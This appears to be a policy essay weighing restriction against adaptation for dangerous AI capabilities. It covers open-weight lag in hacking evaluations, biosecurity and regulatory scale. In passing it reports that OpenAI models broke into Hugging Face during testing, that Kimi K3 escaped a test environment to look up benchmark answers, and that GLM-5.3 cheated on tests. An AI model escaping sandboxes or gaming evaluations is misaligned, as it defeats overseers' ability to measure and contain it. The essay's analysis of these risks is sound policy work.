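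Kapoor and Narayanan worry mainly that restrictions would escalate. Nuclear non-proliferation had a scarce material to control, and it still took decades of diplomacy, permanent inspections and even military confrontation. They argue that without such a material, a government determined to keep an AI capability scarce would have to add restrictions on open-weight models, then on access to hosted ones, and perhaps on researchers' travel. In the 1990s, American officials restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

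A more direct precedent is the fuzzer, a security tool that feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, yet they have mainly helped defenders, who have fuller access to their own systems. The comparison is imperfect because somebody still has to turn a fuzzer's discovery into a working attack, while the newest AI models can do that as well. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that earlier transitions were painful, with 15-year-olds able for a time to take down major shopping sites.

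As part of their case for resilience, they argue against having a few firms supply every model, because a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They therefore suggest cautiously supporting competition and open models. They also suggest less disputed measures, such as early-warning systems and more technical expertise in government.

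In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also published the forecast AI 2027, doubts that distributing capability more widely makes a society better at responding. It asks whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Variety does limit the damage from a shared flaw, but concentration makes it easier to organise a response.

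### Fewer attackers to find, more defenders to prepare

Adaptation avoids the need to identify everyone who has downloaded a model and work out which of them are dangerous, a task that becomes impossible as capable actors multiply. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren reads this as an admission that governments can no longer restrict the AI capabilities behind such attacks to well-meaning users.

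Adaptation shifts the work to the many people and organisations under threat. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and local agencies among those with weak defences. They concede that resilience needs action from far more parties than non-proliferation does, and that this partly explains why governments have neglected it. Issuing an executive order to a few AI companies is much easier than changing budgets, laws and working habits across a whole country.

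The difficulty grows with the number of defenders because the slowest take so long. Suppose that each organisation needs three months on average to protect itself against a new kind of attack, with the same chance of finishing in any month. The share still exposed after t months is e^(−t/3), which gives these results:

| Organisations that must act | Still exposed after six months | Average time until the last is ready |
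|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 12 months |
| 10,000 | 1,350 | 29 months |
| 1,000,000 | 135,000 | 43 months |

A single provider can end a restriction by abandoning it, but preparation isn't complete until every defender has finished. The real delays probably vary more than this suggests, since some organisations will never act, but one automatic update from a software company can protect millions of customers without any effort on their part.

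Organisations that are slow to adapt used to have some accidental protection. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about these organisations, notes that there are more vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit. A small clinic could stay safe because no skilled hacker had time to attack it. Cheap AI labour gives attackers that time, so the clinic becomes less safe even if its own systems are no worse.

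Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, proposes giving small utilities, schools and local governments tested tools that need little expertise, along with instructions and public support. For example, an AI system that has learned a power grid's normal behaviour could flag odd voltages before they damage equipment. Saxe likewise thinks the outcome depends on who adopts AI and how fast, and observes that attackers have also been slow to adopt it. By mid-2026, AI that could help them deceive people had been available for several years without transforming their operations.

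### Attacks that cost less than defences

Critics reply that some contests favour the attacker however well the defenders organise. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that someone attacking a power grid needs to find only one flaw, while its operators have to find and repair every one. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that exploiting a weakness usually takes less coordination than mounting a comprehensive defence. The United States spent heavily on missile defence during the Cold War but never made nuclear weapons obsolete.

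Defence can be worth its cost even when attacks are much cheaper. If an attack costs $1,000 and protecting 100,000 organisations costs $10,000 each, defenders have to spend $1 billion, which is still worthwhile if it prevents $2 billion of harm. The cost difference is a decisive objection only where society can't afford any defence that works.

Software may not be such a case. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that any unchanging system has a finite number of vulnerabilities, so defenders who search hard enough could in principle repair them all. But software rarely stays the same, and the paper cites Andrew Lohn's expectation that AI will lead to more products, and more complex ones, for defenders to protect.

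Biological threats are harder to defend against. Pilz and colleagues doubt that leading developers' better models would always help, since even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of a RAND study, reports that biology now favours the attacker in almost every respect except resources, and that the defender's advantage in resources may shrink as the technology gets cheaper.

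Amodei, who runs Anthropic, explains in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) why the time available may be too short. A pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organised for huge numbers of people. Unless the response is extremely fast, most of the damage happens before it can help. He therefore expects safeguards on AI models to remain the main protection for now.

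He also gives a reason to think that harm would grow faster than N. Today, the few people able to make a biological weapon tend to have long training, good careers and much to lose. AI could give that ability to people who have the motive but lack the skill. If so, the actors AI adds would be more dangerous on average than those who were already capable.

Supporters of adaptation answer that a biological attack must go through several stages before vaccines matter. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can restrict the first two whether or not the attacker used AI. Those restrictions could be much stronger. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He wrote in January 2026 that no federal rule required American suppliers to screen orders,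 and he supports such a rule as an addition to safeguards on models. Stockpiled masks and cleaner indoor air would also help against a pathogen nobody has identified yet, so people can prepare them years ahead.

These replies only partly answer the objection. Screening fails if an attacker can make DNA without a supplier, and one successful release of a pathogen could kill millions. The case for limiting the number of capable actors is much stronger for biological attacks than for hacking.

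### When the AI system is the attacker

Most adaptation measures are designed for human adversaries with limited resources. The AI Futures Project argues that ordinary security measures would fail against an AI system far more capable than people, just as a good password does not protect someone from a determined intelligence agency. Such agencies care about their staff's loyalty because technical security is not enough, and the group thinks AI developers should likewise concentrate on ensuring that their systems don't have harmful goals. Using AI for defence would not help if the defending system had the same hidden aims as the attacking one.

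Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. They expect organisations to try AI systems on minor tasks first and withdraw those that misbehave, and they think secure infrastructure would limit the damage from the rest. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face counts against relying on early trials, because OpenAI's models caused it during testing, when a developer is supposed to catch such behaviour. It also supports the case for secure infrastructure, since better security at either company might have contained the models.

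Bernardi and colleagues include loss of control among their examples. They suggest requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions, auditing AI decisions and removing harmful systems from important posts. These measures suit a gradual handover of authority to machines that people can still switch off. The AI Futures Project accepts that similar controls could be invaluable for gaining time to find better solutions while AI remains close to human ability. Toner makes a larger concession, saying that the argument for adaptation buffers covers misuse by people and being much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that are out of control.

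### How much restriction adaptation needs

The two camps differ less in practice than in their slogans. Toner supports limited restrictions that delay wide availability, including the current practice of keeping the newest models closed for months or years. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release frontier systems in stages. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and consider voluntary testing before release a mild intervention. In the other camp, Hendrycks and colleagues would let technologies that favour defenders spread widely, and deny access only to those that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

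Toner finds that many people who call for non-proliferation turn out, when pressed, to want open releases delayed by a year or two, better protection against theft and a head start for defenders. Toner does not object to these measures. Toner also thinks chip export controls may be useful for limiting who can train frontier models, though they can't stop someone from assembling eight chips in a basement.

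There is still dispute about what happens if the buffer runs out before the defenders are ready. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a country relying on restriction alone would be badly exposed if a single breakthrough made training much cheaper. But in the example above, a government that promised to keep a capability restricted until everyone had prepared would have to wait more than two years for the last of 10,000 organisations and more than three and a half for the last of a million. By then, its temporary delay would require much of the enforcement that non-proliferation does.

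## How long a restricted capability stays restricted

Supporters of restriction and supporters of adaptation disagree partly about how long it takes for a dangerous capability in a closed model to appear in one that anyone can download. A delay of several years would let governments build a regime around a handful of developers and give slow defenders time to prepare, while a delay of a few months would mean that restriction provides only a little extra time. Uren, in Lawfare, assumes a short delay and advises governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

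The capability lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open-weight one. An open-weight release ends the restriction for good, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. The best evidence on the lag comes from hacking, because British and American government institutes regularly test leading models for it.

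### Matching open models with older closed ones

One way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to find the closed model that a new open model equals and count the months between their releases. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in July 2026 with 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest suited a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest required more than ten years' experience. With five attempts at each task, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the leading closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

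AISI also had the models attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier. AISI based its published range of four to seven months for the lag on these results. Its internal tests of open models released from January to September 2025 had put them six to ten months behind. The lag seems to have shrunk, though the newer range comes from tests of only two open models.

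The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) came to a similar answer in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which combines results from several benchmarks. CAISI found that the model's hacking ability is level with that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, and its general ability is level with that of GPT-5.2, a lag of six months. On Epoch AI's cyber index, which merges hacking benchmarks into one scale, the lag is six to seven months. For general ability, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three in its earlier estimate.

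The British and American institutes found GLM-5.2 comparable to closed models that came before Mythos Preview, which was a large jump. When Anthropic asked models to turn flaws in Firefox into working exploits, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scores how far it gets toward taking control. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on this test and Mythos Preview at 57.2%. AISI warned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would make the same jump.

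### From Mythos Preview to open equivalents

The lag can also be measured forward from a closed model's announcement. The obvious starting point is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*).

Another closed model came close within weeks. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), AISI reported on 30 April that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs. Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, had done so in three. Epoch AI argues that the two models were further apart than these results suggested, because both scored near the maximum on many of the early tests. CAISI's figures support that. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on a set of hacking puzzles but scored only 40.7% on ExploitBench.

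Open models caught up one skill at a time. Each delay below ends on the day the model's weights became public or, for the two Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot, on the date by which Moonshot had promised to release them.

| Skill | Closed model | Open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Mythos Preview, 7 April | GLM-5.2, 16 June | 2.3 months |
| Completing The Last Ones at least once | Mythos Preview, 7 April | Kimi K3, 27 July | 3.6 months |
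| Turning flaws into working exploits | Mythos Preview, 7 April | GLM-5.3, about 28 August | 4.7 months |
| Attacking a small network with basic protections | Mythos 5, 9 June | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November | 4.9 months |

The evidence for the top row is the weakest because it comes from a trade-press report, SecureWorld's *Alert*. The skill in that row was also never fully restricted. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such a model.

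How long a capability stays restricted depends heavily on the skill involved, as Kimi K3 shows. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten runs, so by a generous standard it matched Mythos Preview. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

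GLM-5.3 closed most of that gap in August. Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen. That is two and a half times what CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2, though the two tests may have used different settings. Outside testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute judged the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026). In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests* (2026).

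The closest comparison is Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits by itself. Blanco's *GLM-5.3*, a blog article about the dispute that followed, reports that in 410 attempts each, GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 56, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If the attempts were independent, the true difference could be anything from three points in GLM-5.3's favour to six in Mythos Preview's, so the test doesn't show which model is better.

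Anthropic has a stake in this result, because it competes with Z.ai and has defended restricted access. But the American and Japanese government tests also support the result. Fasano and colleagues also cite a September assessment in which CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models for hacking.

By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5, and an open model caught up with that in the autumn. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details:

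| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with antivirus on every machine; attacker starts inside | Completed in 3 of 10 runs | Completed in 2 of 10 |
| Stronger version; attacker starts outside, without a password | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10, but two steps short at best |
| Well-secured network with no known way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With so few runs, these results could miss a real difference. A model that succeeds in three runs out of ten may have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. AISI acknowledges this and says only that the two perform comparably.

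AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held since July. For Mythos 5, the lag was 4.5 months to the launch of Moonshot's online service and 4.9 months to the promised release of the weights. In June, Anthropic forecast a lag of 6 to 12 months for models like Mythos Preview, but Z.ai published a system with a comparable ability to build exploits in under three months.

### What a matching score leaves out

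The simulated networks are easier to attack than a well-run company's. Nobody watches for intruders, setting off an alarm carries no penalty, and the builders planted a route through every network the open models completed. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the one network without a planted route, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models completed it in every finished run. Open models have therefore caught up with the best closed models of June, but not those of December.

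A low success rate is less reassuring than it looks when an attacker can keep trying. Each successful Kimi K3.1 Pro run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, one success on the easiest of the three networks would cost about $140 on average. A criminal could easily afford that and could keep trying against a small business that never checks its logs, but a bank's security staff might notice the first failed attempt.

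Developers can also train for the tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 when CAISI ran it on a private programming test whose questions could not have leaked into the training data. Axios reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise security tasks in controlled environments. Such practice builds real skill, but the gains may be mostly in tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

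Some models cheat on tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes rule-breaking in Irregular's tests. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) recalls that in August Kimi K3 escaped a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. A score earned without cheating may still measure something narrower than the benchmark's name suggests. CyberGym, on which GLM-5.3 slightly beat Mythos 5, tests whether a model can find known flaws. When CyberGym's creators looked for new flaws, 759 crashes yielded only nine confirmed ones, according to Noze's technical commentary *GLM-5.3*.

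These problems mostly make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, but others make them look further behind. AISI did little to draw out the open models' full ability, so it probably underrated them slightly. *How far behind are open models?* adds that the first model to pass a given score is often partly lucky. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to be lucky, which makes the lag look longer. Forward-looking delays have a separate bias because they can be measured only for capabilities that open models have already matched, which leaves out the slowest cases.

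Hardware limits how many people gain a capability on the day a model is released. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, it would fit on three data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters and would need about 21 such chips, or 11 if the owner compressed the weights to half a byte each. The models that match Mythos 5 are therefore still some way from running on Uren's desktop computer.

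Open models also cost less to use than the closed models they match. At the prices AISI used in July, a full-length attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Both open models that caught up with a Mythos model began as weaker open models. Z.ai used the same base model for GLM-5.3 as for GLM-5.2, and Noze's *GLM-5.3* quotes the company crediting every gain to post-training, the stages after pre-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, the score rose from 33.3% to 81% in about three months.

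A developer with a strong general model may need only two or three months to add hacking skills to it. A regulator who watches only for very large new training runs would miss this step.

Part of Kimi K3's general ability may come from closed American models. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. It suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at hacking, since it may have learned mostly from answers about general knowledge and programming. Fable passes risky hacking questions to a weaker model, so anyone copying its outputs would get few good answers to those questions.

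If that explanation is right, filters on closed models slow the copying of restricted skills as well as their direct misuse. But the effect didn't last long in this case, since Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived three months later. Identity checks and limits on bulk questioning could also slow the copying of general ability, which would delay the base models that hacking practice builds on, though nobody has measured by how much.

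Large-scale post-training needs a lot of computing power, so a shortage of chips should lengthen the lag. Pukar Hamal, head of the security company SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China lacked the leading-edge chips and data for a competitive frontier model. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by US export controls. If he is right, better enforcement might have delayed Kimi K3. Otherwise, Moonshot got this close to the frontier with chips it could buy legally, and tighter controls on smuggling would have made little difference.

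When one developer withholds a model, the capability stays restricted only until another developer releases a comparable one. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have offered a similar capability within ten weeks, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash might have done so earlier.

According to Constantin, Moonshot tried a milder form of restraint, removing material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training so that its release wouldn't extend what open models could do. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the company's exploit tasks, compared with 81% for the released version. Leaving it out removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the released model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's network tests. Moonshot put DeepSeek's rival open model at 85.7%, so an attacker could already have downloaded a better model.

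A joint decision by the leading open developers would do more. Based on the evidence from 2026, it would have to include at least Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. That group is small enough to bargain, though all three are Chinese companies competing for the same users. A new entrant could also undermine the agreement.

Epoch AI cautions that its measured capability gap is probably too small because companies keep their most advanced models out of public comparisons, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means*. Keeping a model internal should also lengthen the true lag, because competitors have no outputs to copy.

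A longer restriction doesn't necessarily give society more time to prepare, because Toner's adaptation buffer starts when a capability is demonstrated, not when it first exists. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and announces it in July, and an open equivalent appears in October. The capability stayed out of general circulation for nine months, but outside defenders had only three months' warning. To avoid shortening that warning, a company that keeps its models internal would have to share its test results with governments and software makers.

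Even if open-weight models stay the same number of months behind closed ones, the lag can become more dangerous, because the frontier moves further in that time. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier during 2027. Some of them could then break into the well-secured network that Kimi K3.1 Pro couldn't.

### Whether biology follows the same timetable

The evidence on biological weapons is much thinner. In August 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss model, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI trained one copy to be as capable as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats, using web browsing, and another at hacking puzzles. Neither copy did as well as o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its high-risk level. Compared with other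 open models, gpt-oss added at most a little biological capability, and OpenAI released it.

That study is more than a year old and assessed whether one release was safe, so it doesn't give a lag in months. No newer public study appears to measure the lag for biology the way AISI does for hacking, and AISI says its results don't apply to other capabilities.

General science scores suggest that open models aren't far behind in knowledge. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. Both scores are close to the maximum, so the test may understate the gap. On science olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview scored 83.0%. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. CAISI didn't check whether those answers were correct.

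A four-month lag in general ability is a reasonable first guess for biological knowledge, but a poor guide to weapons capability. Z.ai and Moonshot could improve their models' hacking skill quickly because a computer can check at once whether an exploit works, and the model can try again thousands of times. Checking a laboratory procedure takes materials, equipment and days or weeks of work, so practical biological skill should be slower to train into any model, open or closed.

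## Whether regulators can reach thousands or millions of actors

When an open-weight model catches up with a restricted one, a capability that a few companies controlled becomes available to anyone with suitable hardware. A government that still wants to control that capability then has to oversee thousands of actors, and perhaps millions later. Governments already regulate gun dealers, doctors and drivers in such numbers, so large numbers alone don't make regulation impossible. But regulators need different methods, because inspectors can't visit most of a large population.

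The table orders seven regimes by the number of sites or people they cover. The last four rows use rounded figures.

| Regime | Number regulated | Inspections or checks a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US power reactors | 95 | Inspectors permanently on site | Continuous |
| US laboratories holding dangerous pathogens | 230 | 196 | 85 per 100 laboratories |
| Nuclear safeguards | Over 1,300 sites | Over 3,000 | About 2 per site |
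| Chemical Weapons Convention, industrial plants | About 5,000 | About 240 | 5% |
| US firearms licensees | About 130,000 | 7,000–9,000 | 5–7% |
| US prescribers and handlers of controlled drugs | About 2 million | No routine visit for most | Close to zero |
| US drivers | About 240 million | About 20 million traffic stops | 8% |

### Reactors and pathogen laboratories

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees 95 commercial reactors, 90 of which earned its top performance rating for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Two inspectors work permanently at each plant. Until recently, a typical reactor received 2,018 hours of direct inspection a year. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) describes a plan to reduce this to 1,245. The commission voted for a leaner programme in March 2026. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies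 in the Reactor Oversight Process* gives the industry's improved record as the main reason for the 38% cut.

Even inspectors who are always present can miss a serious fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that inspectors had known of signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognized their importance.

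American laboratories must register with the Federal Select Agent Program before they can keep pathogens such as anthrax or Ebola. The programme had 230 registered organisations at the end of 2024 and made 196 inspections that year, some of them of new applicants. The FBI also checks the records of everyone who wants access to the pathogens. These checks ruled out 18 applicants in 2024, and 8,902 people had approval at the end of the year. The programme reports no deaths among laboratory workers, and no illness among the public, from work in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003.

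This safety record comes with long delays for some applicants. One organisation applied in 2019 and got approval in 2024. If an AI regulator took five years to decide on an application, open-weight equivalents of the model would have appeared long before the decision.

The programme's accident reports also show the limits of a register. Of the 273 accidental releases reported in 2024, 190 came from unregistered laboratories. These include hospital and diagnostic laboratories, which may unexpectedly find a dangerous pathogen in a patient's sample. Unregistered laboratories accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical follow-up, though nobody fell ill. Inspectors have little influence on organisations that don't know they are handling something dangerous, however closely they watch the registered sites.

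Between 2004 and 2015, a laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground, a military site in Utah, inadvertently made 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors, according to GAO. Federal News Network reports that a research facility found live anthrax in a 2007 shipment that Dugway had certified as dead, and that Dugway had ignored its own test showing that the anthrax was live. In a review of similar incidents, GAO found that the federal programme had no consistent written criteria for handling them, and described oversight of such laboratories as fragmented and self-policing.

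### Nuclear and chemical treaties

The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, checks that states don't divert nuclear material into weapons. In 2024 it carried out over 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 sites. In 2023 its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or about 11 days per site.

The IAEA's inspection workload has hardly changed for years. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* gives 3,011 verifications and 1,314 sites for that year, even though the amount of nuclear material under safeguards had grown by 24% since 2010. Nuclear sites are expensive to build, so their number grows slowly. An AI inspectorate could not count on such slow growth, because the cost of a given AI capability falls several-fold each year.

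The IAEA also depends on states to let its inspectors in. After military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors returned to many undamaged facilities, but the agency's director general said in November that full inspections had not resumed (IAEA 2025). The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* said that Iran had gone more than five months without sending required reports on its uranium.

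Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors make about 240 visits a year to roughly 5,000 industrial plants. That averages about one visit per plant every twenty years, although inspectors visit the riskier plants more often. It is also much harder for inspectors to find what a government has hidden than to check what it has declared. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018.

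### Dealers, doctors and drivers

The US firearms bureau inspects about one in seventeen licensees each year. In 2013, the Justice Department's inspector general found that more than half of licensees had gone five years without an inspection. But dealers have to run a background check on each buyer, so the bureau can influence tens of millions of gun owners by regulating 130,000 businesses.

People can avoid these checks by buying from a private seller in many states, or by making a gun themselves from a kit or with a 3D printer. American police reported about 20,000 suspected home-made guns in 2021, ten times as many as in 2016. Home-made guns are the closest parallel to an AI model that someone runs at home, because once the design and tools are widely available, people no longer need a dealer.

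About two million doctors, pharmacies and others are registered to handle controlled drugs. Most prescribers never get a routine visit from a federal inspector. The government relies instead on drug distributors, which have to report suspicious orders, and on pharmacists, who can refuse a doubtful prescription.

That system failed during the opioid epidemic. Distributors shipped about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012, and the government's database recorded the sales. The three largest distributors later agreed to pay up to $21 billion to settle claims. A firm that earns money on every sale has a reason not to look closely at its customers, and companies that rent out chips will have the same reason.

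Drivers are the largest group, and regulators rely on many controls to reach them. Drivers need licences, cars carry number plates, manufacturers have to meet safety standards, and insurers charge careless drivers more. Police make about 20 million traffic stops a year, yet about 40,000 people still die annually on American roads. Societies accept this partly because each crash harms only a few people and the total is fairly predictable. A similar failure rate would be acceptable for AI-assisted shoplifting, but not for a capability that could kill millions in a single incident.

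### How many inspectors an AI regulator would need

These records make it possible to estimate the staff an AI regulator would need. Let N be the number of actors and d the average days of inspection that each receives in a year. If an inspector spends 150 days a year on inspections, and the rest on training, travel and reports, then

inspectors needed = N × d / 150

The old reactor programme's 2,018 hours equal about 252 eight-hour days. Nuclear safeguards take about 11 days per site. The lightest option in the table is a one-day visit to a random 5% of actors each year, which is close to the share of firearms licensees inspected.

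| Inspection rate | 30 actors | 3,000 actors | 3 million actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 252 days each | 50 inspectors | 5,000 | 5 million |
| 11 days each | 2 | 220 | 220,000 |
| One day for 5% of actors | Fewer than 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

A regulator with a staff of 50 could oversee thirty developers as closely as regulators oversee nuclear reactors. With a staff of 220, which a large country could easily afford, it could visit 3,000 actors as often as the IAEA visits nuclear sites. For three million actors, the reactor rate would take more inspectors than there are actors. The lightest inspection rate would still be affordable, but inspectors would visit each actor once every twenty years on average. If the 71 officials who enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models made all the visits, the average time between visits would be about 280 years.

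AI systems could reduce the number of inspectors a regulator needs by reading records and flagging unusual ones for a person to examine. This would help with firms that keep honest logs and hand them over, but not with people who never tell the regulator they run a model.

Random checks can still deter ordinary rule-breaking if the penalty is large enough. An actor who saves $10,000 by ignoring a rule and has a 5% chance of getting caught will lose money on average only if the fine exceeds $200,000. With one visit every 280 years, the fine would have to exceed $2.8 million. Many small actors couldn't pay that, so fines would have the same judgment-proof problem as liability.

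Random checks are even less effective at finding a few very dangerous people. Suppose 300 of the three million actors plan to cause serious harm. Visiting 5% of all actors each year would reach about 15 of those 300 a year, and only if all 300 had registered.

With this many actors, a regulator can do far more by supervising the firms that serve them. If all three million actors rented their computing from thirty companies, fifty inspectors could supervise those companies at the old reactor rate, and each company would check 100,000 customers. This only works if the actors need the companies, as drivers need car makers and patients need pharmacies. Regulators must also be able to identify what they regulate. American rules require most registered drones to broadcast their identity and position in flight, but a model running on a private computer sends out no such signal.

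### The failure of encryption controls

The American government's attempt to control encryption shows what can happen when restricted software becomes cheap to run and easy to copy. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades after the Second World War, encryption required special machines or expensive mainframes, and intelligence agencies dominated the research. In the 1970s, academic researchers published powerful methods of their own, and by the early 1990s a personal computer could run them.

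American law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies needed a licence to export encryption, and could easily get one only for weak versions, usually with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and trying every 128-bit key would take about 3 × 10^26 times as long. In 1997, a graduate student at Berkeley used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Cheaper computing had therefore undermined the policy both by putting strong encryption on home computers and by making the permitted version easy to break.

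The controls were also hard to enforce against people who wanted to publish. Phil Zimmermann, the programmer whom federal investigators pursued for releasing encryption software, had his source code printed as a book because the export rules did not cover printed material. People abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without filing charges. Protesters also wore T-shirts printed with the code for RSA, another encryption method. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay includes a picture of one.

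Officials relaxed the rules for several reasons. Online shopping needed strong encryption, which foreign companies could sell and American companies could not. In 1999, a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that licensing the publication of encryption source code violated the First Amendment, although the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000, the Clinton administration allowed companies to export most consumer products with strong encryption after a single review. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites into using weak keys that were still in their software because of the 1990s limits.

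The collapse of export controls on encryption is good evidence that controls on software are hard to maintain. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* (Sherman, 2026) draws on a wider history in which export controls on software and data fared far worse than those on physical goods. But the encryption case is weaker evidence that governments should stop trying. Encryption mainly protects people, so the collapse of the controls led to safer banking and private messages. If the controls had covered a tool for breaking encryption, their collapse would have exposed the same banks and messages to anyone who downloaded it. An AI model that can find flaws in software helps attackers and defenders alike, and one that can design a pathogen may help attackers much more than defenders.

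Governments can also supervise AI companies before a model's release, which they could not do with encryption software in the 1990s. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, whereas one programmer could write strong encryption software at home. Once a model's weights are public, the two cases look much more alike, though a large model still takes far more hardware to run than an encryption program did.

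### Identity checks by cloud providers

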